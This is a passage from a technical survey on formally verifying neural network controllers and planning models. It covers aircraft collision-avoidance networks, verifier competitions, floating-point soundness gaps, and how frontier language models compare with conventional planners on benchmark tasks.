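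4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In that case, an encounter can begin normally and end in a near-collision.
5. Replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use a finer grid and try again.

The second step can be exact because the equations of motion are linear while a command is in force. Working backward also saves computation by skipping the vast majority of encounters, in which the aircraft never come close.

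A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees had 1,267,200 cells. The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed when the encounters were replayed. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from outside the system's range. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder is within range, but the aircraft still collide. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network steers it back into that path.

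Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs never allows a near-collision when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This proof does not cover the original networks, whose inputs are not rounded. The proof failed at speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the search found a near-collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second.

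Simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the vertical separation was changing and found only about seven near-collisions. In all of them, the aircraft flew at 343 feet per second or less.

The results of Katz and colleagues and of Bak and Tran are compatible because a network can satisfy many properties about single decisions and still allow a collision. Property 3, for example, guarantees that a network commands a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough, goes in the right direction or lasts long enough.

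The networks were an early research prototype, while Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as the logic used in operation. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the tables, so their study doesn't show whether the errors came from the compression or from the original design. It also doesn't show that neural networks can't be used safely for collision avoidance. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, retraining the networks, or keeping the rounding step in the finished system so that the proof applies to it.

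### A proof for unlimited time

Checking a network's individual decisions can establish that flight is safe if the properties checked are derived from a proof about the whole system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) do this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. They first need a proof in differential dynamic logic that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. A network verifier then checks that the network always picks a permitted action.

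The toy rover from the earlier sections, which must stay within a meter of its center line, gives a simple example. Its offset follows x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u. The next offset is within the corridor exactly when

−2 − 2x ≤ u ≤ 2 − 2x

The verifier has to show that the network's output u(x) satisfies both inequalities of this envelope for every x from −1 to 1. The network returns −x, which satisfies both. The check examines only the network and doesn't simulate the plant, but it proves that the rover stays in the corridor for any number of steps.

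Teuber and colleagues reused the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved, applying them to eight research networks that give vertical advice. These networks, known as VerticalCAS, are also a benchmark for closed-loop verifiers. Each one handles one previous advisory and has 270 ReLU neurons. The safe regions have curved boundaries because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola, but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The new tool therefore encloses the curves between straight pieces, then checks each apparent violation against the exact curve.

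They considered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, and 6 to 40 seconds away from a possible near-collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | 0 |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute (2 networks) | Unsafe | 5.2 to 5.5 hours | 34,658 and 49,428 |
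| Stronger climb or descent (4 networks) | Unsafe | 3.7 to 4.9 hours | 5,259 to 11,323 |

In one violation, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switches the instruction to a descent at the same rate, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later.

The guarantee for the two safe networks has no time limit, unlike the results of closed-loop reachability analysis. However, it covers only encounters that start within the proven safe region. It also does not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, so a network could still fail to warn the pilot when it should. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found violations in these two networks as well.

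### What aviation authorities accept as evidence

Aviation authorities accept formal proof as part of the evidence for ordinary software. Airborne software usually has to meet the DO-178C standard. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, explains how developers can use theorem proving, model checking and similar methods in place of some reviews and tests. Developers must show that the method is sound and that the formal model matches the software, and they still have to run tests on the flight computer.

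A trained network fits this process badly because DO-178C calls for developers to trace code back to written requirements, and no requirement explains an individual weight. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since published guidance for machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained model's behavior. The paper covers systems that assist or work with people, but not fully autonomous ones. EASA followed this with a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have also been working on a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and certifying machine-learning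 components.

Under this approach, a proof about a network is one piece of evidence among several. A developer who proves that a network always stays within a safe envelope must still show that the training data were adequate, that the assumptions about other aircraft were realistic, and that the onboard network computes the same outputs as the one in the proof.

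## How do the two approaches differ, and how large a problem can each handle?

Model checking explores a model that a person wrote, while network verification bounds a function learned in training. Most other differences follow from this one. The table lists the network alone and the closed loop separately because they differ in almost every row.

| | Planning model | Network alone | Network with plant |
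|---|---|---|---|
| Object checked | A transition system that a person described | A formula with fixed weights | The formula combined with equations of motion |
| State space | Discrete and usually finite | A continuous box of inputs, with no steps in time | Continuous |
| Source of the structure | The modeler's choice of variables and actions | Training | Training and physics |
| Usual properties | Safety and liveness in temporal logic | Allowed outputs for every input in the box | Reach-avoid and stability |
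| Time horizon | Unlimited, except in bounded checking | One decision | A fixed number of steps, or unlimited with a certificate |
| Answer | Exact for the model, if the search finishes | Bounds at first, exact for ReLU networks after enough splits | Mostly over-approximate |
| Counterexample | A run whose actions suggest a repair | An input, with no hint about which weights to change | A starting state and the run that follows from it |
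| After a change | Test the edited action against the old invariant, and search again if that fails | Repeat the whole check after retraining | Repeat the network check, then recompute the reachable sets or recheck the certificate |

### Repairs and repeated proofs

A counterexample to a planning model often suggests how to fix the model. "Drive, then deploy" showed the rover's engineer that one precondition was missing. An input that makes a network steer the wrong way is less helpful, because the output depends on thousands of weights. Engineers usually add the input to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again, but the new network may fail on other inputs.

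A small edit to a planning model may require very little new work. Suppose the engineer gives the rover with the antenna a solar panel, which adds an action that gains one unit of charge at the study site. The antenna rule was itself an inductive invariant, so the checker only has to test whether the new action can break it. The action changes neither the rover's position nor the antenna, so the proof still holds.

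With the solar panel, the proof that the rover is never on the ridge with charge 0 no longer works. It relied on the charge being odd on the ridge and even everywhere else, but the panel can raise the charge at the site from 2 to 3. The claim is also now false, because from the site with charge 3 the rover can drive to the ridge, back to the site and to the ridge again, arriving with charge 0.

Retraining can change every weight, so the verifier has to check the new network from the beginning, but results that don't depend on the weights remain valid. For example, Teuber and colleagues' proof that a control envelope is safe would still hold, and engineers would only have to show that the new network stays within the envelope. A Lyapunov function for the old network might also work for the new one, but the verifier would have to check it again over the whole region.

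### The worst cases

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description, usually in the worst case. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence that the answer is yes. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

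| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Does a planning problem with yes-or-no variables have a plan? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a model described by variables and actions satisfy a formula in LTL or CTL? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can some input in a box make a ReLU network violate linear constraints? | NP-complete |
| Does a closed loop ever enter a forbidden region, with no time limit? | Undecidable in general |

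Tom Bylander proved the result about planning in 1994, and Katz and colleagues proved the one about networks in their paper on Reluplex.

Planning is harder in theory because a plan can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. For example, a planner might have to turn on all 20 switches in a row that starts with every switch off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The row acts as a binary counter, so the plan takes 1,048,575 steps, although the model has only 20 actions. A counterexample for a network, by contrast, is a single input that can be checked by running the network once. Planning is also in NP if the plan is limited to a modest number of steps, which is why bounded model checking can use a SAT solver.

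To show that the network problem is as hard as any in NP, one can turn a logical formula into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, and a few more that rule out values between 0 and 1, asking whether the formula can be true becomes a question about the network's output.

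The 2025 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, included 100 networks built this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven tools solved all of them, while the others solved between 10% and 59%. So some tools can handle even networks modeled on a hardness proof at this size, although a modern SAT solver would solve the original formulas almost instantly.

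Whether a ReLU controller with a linear plant ever enters a given region is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. In 1994, Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear function of two variables can simulate any computer program. A ReLU controller with a linear plant also applies a piecewise-linear function repeatedly. A general method for deciding whether such a loop ever enters a region would therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, such as the ones that use certificates. If the number of steps is fixed, the question about a ReLU network and a linear plant is in NP again, because the verifier can treat the whole run as one larger network.

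These results make it very unlikely that any tool will be fast on every input. They don't predict how hard engineers' actual problems are, or which approach can handle larger ones. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, argues for faster methods on the grounds that network verification is NP-complete and slow, but NP-completeness alone cannot explain why one network takes a second to verify and another of the same size takes days.

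The PSPACE result can overstate the difficulty, because many models have short inductive invariants. Finding one may take hours, but checking it only requires looking at single steps of the model. For hardware designs, Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) describe a checker that confirms a model checker's proof by showing that five SAT formulas have no solution. In the 2025 hardware competition, finding the answers to all the bit-level problems took 900 hours, and checking them took 33 hours.

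### States and activation patterns

A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n states, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns, or combinations of active and inactive neurons. These numbers are poor measures of difficulty because many of the states or patterns may never occur, and a good method handles many at once.

The number of inputs limits how many activation patterns can occur. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between inactive and active at a flat boundary in the input space. With d inputs, n such boundaries divide the space into at most

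C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, so the first layer has at most about 2.4 million patterns instead of 2^50, which is about 10^15. With 50 or more inputs, all 2^50 could occur. Later layers divide the regions further, but a small box of inputs crosses only some of the boundaries.

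Most of the structure in planning models comes from the way people write them, with each action usually mentioning only a few variables. This is why the decision diagram for "on the ridge with the antenna deployed" stays the same size when the battery has a million times as many levels, why a model checker needs to follow only one order for switching on ten unrelated instruments, and why it can prove the antenna rule without considering the battery. The checker can detect this independence directly from the list of actions.

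In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so a verifier usually cannot drop a neuron or treat two of them as independent. It can still use stable neurons and terms that cancel to simplify the problem, but it has to find them by calculation, and these simplifications may no longer hold when the input box grows or someone retrains the network.

A model written by hand can still be hard to search. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that decision diagrams for binary multiplication grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, regardless of the variable order. A trained network, on the other hand, can be made easier to verify, since training with interval bounds can give it many stable neurons.

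### The network verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is the best source of comparable results for open-loop verification of networks. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and in 2025 they allowed at most six hours for each benchmark, a set of related problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

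Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track (95%), finding 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. This rate depends on the choice of problems, since 1,080 of them came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, all of which it solved. Without that benchmark, its rate was 92%. The 124 problems it failed to solve all involved image classifiers.

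The 2026 competition was much larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the regular track, according to Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. The regular track is for benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote to include. In 2026 it included several from the 2025 extended track, among them the stability benchmark, the traffic sign classifiers and the very large image classifier VGG16. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN had results on the first two.

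A newcomer called vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the established techniques, including linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a GPU. It finished ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which research groups had developed over several years.

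Another entry, SuperSimple, used only basic methods. It searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds with fixed and adjusted slopes, and stops without an answer if these are inconclusive. It never splits a problem into cases. It still came ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools, although each of those entered fewer benchmarks.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner solved every problem involving the smallest and largest networks and had the most trouble with those in between.

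| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
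| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input box into small pieces until its bounds are tight. Dividing each input's range into ten would give a hundred pieces. For a color image with 3,072 inputs, dividing each range in two would give about 10^925 pieces, so the verifier has to split neurons instead. The lattice networks also contain many zero weights, which raise their parameter count without making them more complex.

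**Size of the input region.** VGG16 has many more inputs, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Almost all of its neurons are then likely to be stable, leaving the verifier few neurons to split. α,β-CROWN also solved 99 of the 100 problems in MetaRoom, a benchmark of image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera in these problems moves only about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A proof about such a small movement provides little assurance about a robot that drives around a room. Controllers need proofs over much larger regions, which are feasible mainly because controllers have few inputs.

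The operations in a network also affect how hard it is to verify, because linear functions bound some of them poorly. α,β-CROWN solved only 62.5% of the verification problems for the vision transformers, even though they have about two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG16.

**Training and arrangement of the weights.** As the two versions of the toy steering network showed, networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by making stable neurons unstable without changing the function. Its benchmark modified networks from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the resulting problems, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%, although nnenum had solved all the ordinary ACAS Xu problems.

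The choice of problems also affects the success rates. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, removed images that basic linear bounds could verify, so the 65% success rate applies only to harder images.

Results on the unchanged ACAS Xu networks show how much the tools have improved. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, including those that Reluplex had left undecided in 2017. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

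Closed-loop verification can handle only much smaller problems. The plants in this year's ARCH competition, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, had at most 12 state variables. *Closing the Loop* calls scalability the central obstacle, because current tools cannot handle the networks and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems.

### How far model checkers reach

Model checkers also have competitions, but none specializes in planning models. Among the systems used in them, hardware designs are the closest to a planning model with yes-or-no variables. Each one-bit memory cell, or latch, is a variable, so a design with 1,000 latches has up to 2^1,000 states.

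*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) covers 330 bit-level safety problems. Each tool had an hour per problem on 16 processor cores. The winner, rIC3, solved 274 of them (83%), with 175 proofs and 99 counterexamples, and separate programs confirmed every answer. In the liveness track, nuXmv solved 220 of 264 problems, also 83%.

The kind of data matters here too, much as the kind of layer does for networks. The best tool solved only 53% of 310 designs with arrays, which represent memory.

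Another competition uses Petri nets, a notation for systems in which many things happen at once. A net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move tokens between them. The 2026 contest used 147 models in 1,953 versions (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*). The largest new model, of a supply chain, had up to 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions. If each place held at most one token, a net of that size could have up to 2^130,004 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

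The tool Tapaal answered 96% of the questions about whether certain states are reachable and 74% of the questions in CTL, with a limit of 30 or 60 minutes per run. Counting the reachable states exactly is harder than answering one question about them, because a checker answering one question can often ignore the parts of the net that don't affect the answer. The tool that did best at describing whole state spaces computed about 70% of the requested figures.

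As with networks, the length of a model's description can be a misleading guide to its size. One of the new models had only four places and three transitions in its compact form, in which tokens carry data. Such a form can represent a much larger system, as an action schema can before grounding.

Software has even larger state spaces. Ten 32-bit variables have 2^320 combinations of values, more than the activation patterns of a network with 300 neurons. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition that included 36,402 tasks with C programs. Some tasks came from Linux device drivers, and 836 came from the module that runs Intel's TDX technology for isolating virtual machines. The verifiers had to check, among other things, whether programs were free of memory errors and whether they eventually stopped. These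 tools combine model checking with other methods of program analysis.

α,β-CROWN's 95% success rate and rIC3's 83% do not establish whether networks or hand-written models are easier to verify, because the two competitions used different problems and time limits. The organizers of the hardware competition had also removed every problem that all the participants could solve within ten seconds.

A more direct comparison comes from Vinzent and colleagues, who gave learned planning policies to nuXmv, the model checker that later won the 2025 hardware liveness track. nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, although their networks had at most 128 hidden neurons, far fewer than the number of variables in many models it can handle.

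## What can still go wrong after a proof succeeds?

A successful proof shows that a model satisfies a specification. The real machine can still fail if it differs from the model, if the specification leaves out a danger, or if the onboard computer rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. The verifier may also contain a bug. Most of these problems affect both planners and networks, though not equally.

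### The model differs from the machine

In the single-pendulum benchmark at ARCH, a network uses a motor to bring a tilted pole closer to upright. The pole's angle θ from the vertical follows

θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T

where θ'' is the angular acceleration and T is the motor's torque. The pole starts at an angle of 1 to 1.175 radians and may be falling at up to 0.2 radians per second. From half a second to one second after the start, θ must stay between 0 and 1.

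Sasaki and colleagues report that in 2026 CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets this requirement, while immrax found a violation. The tools had disagreed in the same way in 2025, when NNV also found a proof. None of them made a mistake. immrax models the torque as changing continuously, while the other tools model the network as reading the state every 0.05 seconds and holding the torque in between. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the different verdicts to this difference in the problem. With continuous control, a pole that starts with the largest angle and speed is still beyond 1 radian after half a second.

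The proofs apply only to a controller that updates the torque 20 times a second. If an engineer installed a faster computer that updated it a thousand times a second, the loop would behave much more like immrax's model and could violate the requirement. The benchmark also sets gravity to 1 and friction to zero. With Earth's gravity and a half-meter pole, the first coefficient in the equation would be about 20 instead of 2, so the proofs do not cover such a pole.

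Planning models can also be inaccurate or incomplete. A rover can run out of charge if a climb uses twice as much as the domain model assumes. The Spin model of Remote Agent's executive did not include the code that later deadlocked in flight.

The usual remedy for a mismatch between the model and the real system is to include it in the model as a disturbance, but the proof then covers only disturbances of the assumed size and kind. The unicycle benchmark, a simple car model, allows an acceleration error of at most 0.0001, which can change the car's speed by only about 0.001 in ten seconds. JuliaReach treats this error as constant during each run, so its proof does not cover an error that varies. A larger disturbance would be more realistic, but it would also enlarge the reachable sets. This benchmark leaves little room for larger sets because the car reaches its target only at the last moment.

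People can also behave differently from the model. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. Some tools cannot handle all the combinations efficiently, so the rules let them assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under the first assumption but found a violation under the second.

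Sometimes the model of the plant is a trained network. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the 2025 benchmark on the stability of a drone controller replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. To transfer a proof from this benchmark to the original equations, someone would have to bound the approximation error and include it as a disturbance.

Engineers can compare a model with recorded runs of the machine. If a recorded state falls outside the set the model predicted, the model is wrong. However many runs match, they do not show that the model is right in conditions nobody has recorded.

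### The specification misses the danger

The VerticalCAS benchmark also shows how a property can hold without ensuring safety. It requires two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the first ten seconds, but they start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation. A proof does not establish that they will still be far enough apart vertically when that happens, 15 seconds after the requirement ends. A violation does not mean a near-collision either, because the aircraft are still far apart horizontally during the first ten seconds. The ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks likewise did not rule out near-collisions.

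Classifiers are often verified for robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged, but a robust answer can still be wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified a network's answers for 82% of 500,000 test cases from a particle physics task. The network's answer was both certified and correct in 62% of the cases, so about a quarter of the certified answers were wrong.

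Specifications for planners can fail in the same way. In one example, the goal was only for a diver to take a photograph in a cave, and the diver took it but was trapped there.

One remedy is to specify the outcome that matters, such as "no near-collision", and derive the requirements on individual decisions from a proof about the whole system, as Teuber and colleagues did with their control envelope. Engineers can also check that a specification rejects runs they already know to be dangerous. Neither method can reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

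### No formula describes everything a camera might see

A network that steers an aircraft by camera takes an image as input. An engineer can easily specify a range of positions on a taxiway, but no formula describes all the images a camera could record from them. Allowing every combination of pixels would include images that no camera would produce, and the network would almost certainly fail on some of them.

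Sydney Katz and colleagues, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), replaced the camera with a second network, the generator. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the generator to produce a plausible image for any given position and heading of the aircraft.
2. Feed the generator's output directly into the controller, so that the two form a single network.
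3. Bound the output of this combined network over a range of positions and headings.
4. Combine these bounds with the aircraft's equations of motion, as for any other closed loop.

Kaulen and colleagues, who describe a benchmark based on this system, explain that the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two values from −0.8 to 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can therefore split a small input box instead of dealing with every pixel. Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it toward the center for all images that the generator can produce.

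Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) reduced the overestimation in this method by joining several control steps into one larger network. The verifier then retains more of the dependence between consecutive steps.

Both proofs depend on the generator. If all the training images show a dry taxiway, the generator may never produce an image of the sun reflecting off puddles, and then neither proof covers what the aircraft does in those conditions. Widening the range of the two extra inputs adds images, but some may be unrealistic and cause false alarms.

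Katz and colleagues proposed measuring how much of a set of plausible images an image generator can reproduce. This can reveal images the generator misses, but only among those someone has collected. A benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues tests whether a generated image of a car shows it at the requested distance. A separate trained network estimates that distance, so the test is only as reliable as that network.

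Another approach calculates the images from a detailed three-dimensional scan, as the MetaRoom benchmark does for indoor scenes. The images then follow from geometry, but the proof covers only the scene as scanned, so it does not account for someone walking into the room.

A planner also has this problem if it relies on a vision system to report that "the path is clear", because the proof about the planner assumes that the report is true.

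### Computers round their numbers

Most proofs about networks use real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Therefore

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the 64-bit format, both results are 1. A network's output can thus depend on the number format and the order in which the computer adds numbers.

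In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to refute robustness claims made by the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just confirm that the network's answer was robust. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and tried to make it give that answer by adding tiny random changes. This worked in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five ways of running the network. *CROWN*, whose looser bounds leave a margin, did not certify any of the darkened digit images they tested, but they could make it fail too by constructing a special network.

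The darkened images were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images.

An attacker can exploit rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden neuron that computes a sum like the one above and changes the network's answers if the result differs from usual. One network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was right 98% of the time when a graphics processor handled ten images at once, but almost never when the same processor handled them one by one.

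Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN. All ten detected the network whose behavior depended on the number of images, but none detected the one that depended on the number format when its trigger was a format other than the verifier's own. All ten also missed a network with a rarer trigger, although none of the eight computing environments in the study activated that trigger.

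Networks without such sabotage are much less vulnerable. Murray examined a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. It calculates a limit L on how quickly the gap between the highest score and any other score can change as the input changes. If every gap is greater than L · ε, no input change of size ε or less can alter the answer. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at values of ε below about 0.000002. At the usual values, the search found none for the test images, most of which passed the check by a wide margin.

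Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer and canceled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point it leaves large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, at least 24 of them wrongly. For a network that classifies small color images, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

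A verifier can rule out these errors by bounding the rounding error and requiring a correspondingly larger gap. Murray found that this reduced the share of certified digit images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. For the color images, the share fell from 46% to 19%, or to 33% when the certifier could also measure rounding errors with a more precise run of the network. α,β-CROWN, CORA, NNV and several other leading verifiers do not yet account for rounding when the network runs.

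The bound is valid only if the onboard computer follows the assumed rounding rules. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to require strong assumptions of this kind, and a fixed order of operations would make it much easier. Jia and Rinard suggest networks whose values are multiples of a fixed step, so that the computer can remove small errors by rounding to the nearest multiple. Researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

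Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that earlier attempts with general software verifiers gave mixed results. According to Murray, such tools remain limited to small networks.

In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025), Wu told participants in the 2025 network verification competition that, because of rounding, some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another. The organizers therefore published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property on the organizers' own computer. In the other, an input also counted if it came within a millionth of violating the property.

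These problems affect planners that calculate fuel or time in floating point, but not those that use only whole numbers, such as battery levels from 0 to 4.

### The verifier makes a mistake

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. Kaulen and colleagues counted the following errors among the 2,699 problems in the competition's regular track. The counts include cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a counterexample.

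| Tool | Errors, strict check | Errors, tolerance of a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors, but it only samples inputs, and its developer describes its "no violation" answers as unsound. The last column also counts claimed proofs as errors if they conflict with a counterexample accepted under the tolerance. Some of these proofs may be correct, because the counterexample may come very close to a violation without being one.

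The counts of false proofs may also be too low. If tools disagree, the organizers accept a violation only if someone supplies a working counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed when no tool finds one. Sometimes there is no second tool's result to compare. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, only one tool solved at least ten of the vision transformer problems, taking less than two seconds for each.

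Benchmarks with known answers can expose such errors. The networks built from logical formulas include 50 that violate their property and 50 that satisfy it. In another benchmark, SoundnessBench, every network has a counterexample that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. The 2025 scoring did not yet use these known answers to settle disputes. Benchmarks can also test a verifier on only a limited set of problems.

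A stronger remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the toy steering network, which subtracts the output of its right-turn neuron from that of its left-turn neuron, a proof that the turn rate u never reaches 1.2 could consist of two cases:

- If the left-turn neuron is active, it returns −x. The right-turn neuron's output is never negative, so u ≤ −x. Since x ≥ −1, u is at most 1.
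- If the left-turn neuron is inactive, it returns 0, so u is at most 0.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover all possibilities and that the inequalities in each rule out 1.2. It doesn't need to search, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Hardware model checkers and some planning tools already use this approach. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the network competition.

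Such proofs can be very long because branch and bound may examine hundreds of thousands of cases for one property. The checker must also be correct. Murray used a proof assistant to check the theory behind the new certifier, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

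## Why do systems built on foundation models lack comparable guarantees?

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Systems built on such models lack comparable guarantees partly because verifiers cannot yet bound the outputs of networks that large. Most of what these systems do also has no formal specification and no complete model of the environment, so even a much faster verifier would have few properties to prove.

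### Two ways to use a foundation model

A language model can serve as the rover's planner. An operator types "fetch a sample from the study site and be back before dark", and the model writes a list of actions, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even if it receives a PDDL domain model with the request, it does not run a search algorithm with known properties, as a conventional planner does.

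A robot model can serve as the controller. Several times a second, it takes the latest camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the gray rock", and returns motion commands for the wheels and arm. It is a policy, like the small steering network, but its inputs are images and text instead of two numbers. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the growing complexity that makes such general policies useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

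### Language models can now plan

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) show in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models no longer plan badly. Until recently, their poor planning was a simpler explanation for the lack of guarantees. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with the validator VAL. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The block-stacking tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in the widely used test PlanBench.

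| Planner or model | Tasks solved | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger models have come out since these tests, but their results vary a lot between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 of 45 in a domain about rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The language models also need large GPU clusters, while the conventional planners run on a single processor core.

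A high success rate doesn't prove that a model will always plan correctly. Even if a model solved all 360 tasks, we could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 0.8% of tasks from the same distribution. At that rate, a rover that needs ten plans a day could get a bad one about every 12 days. The score provides no guarantee for tasks from another distribution.

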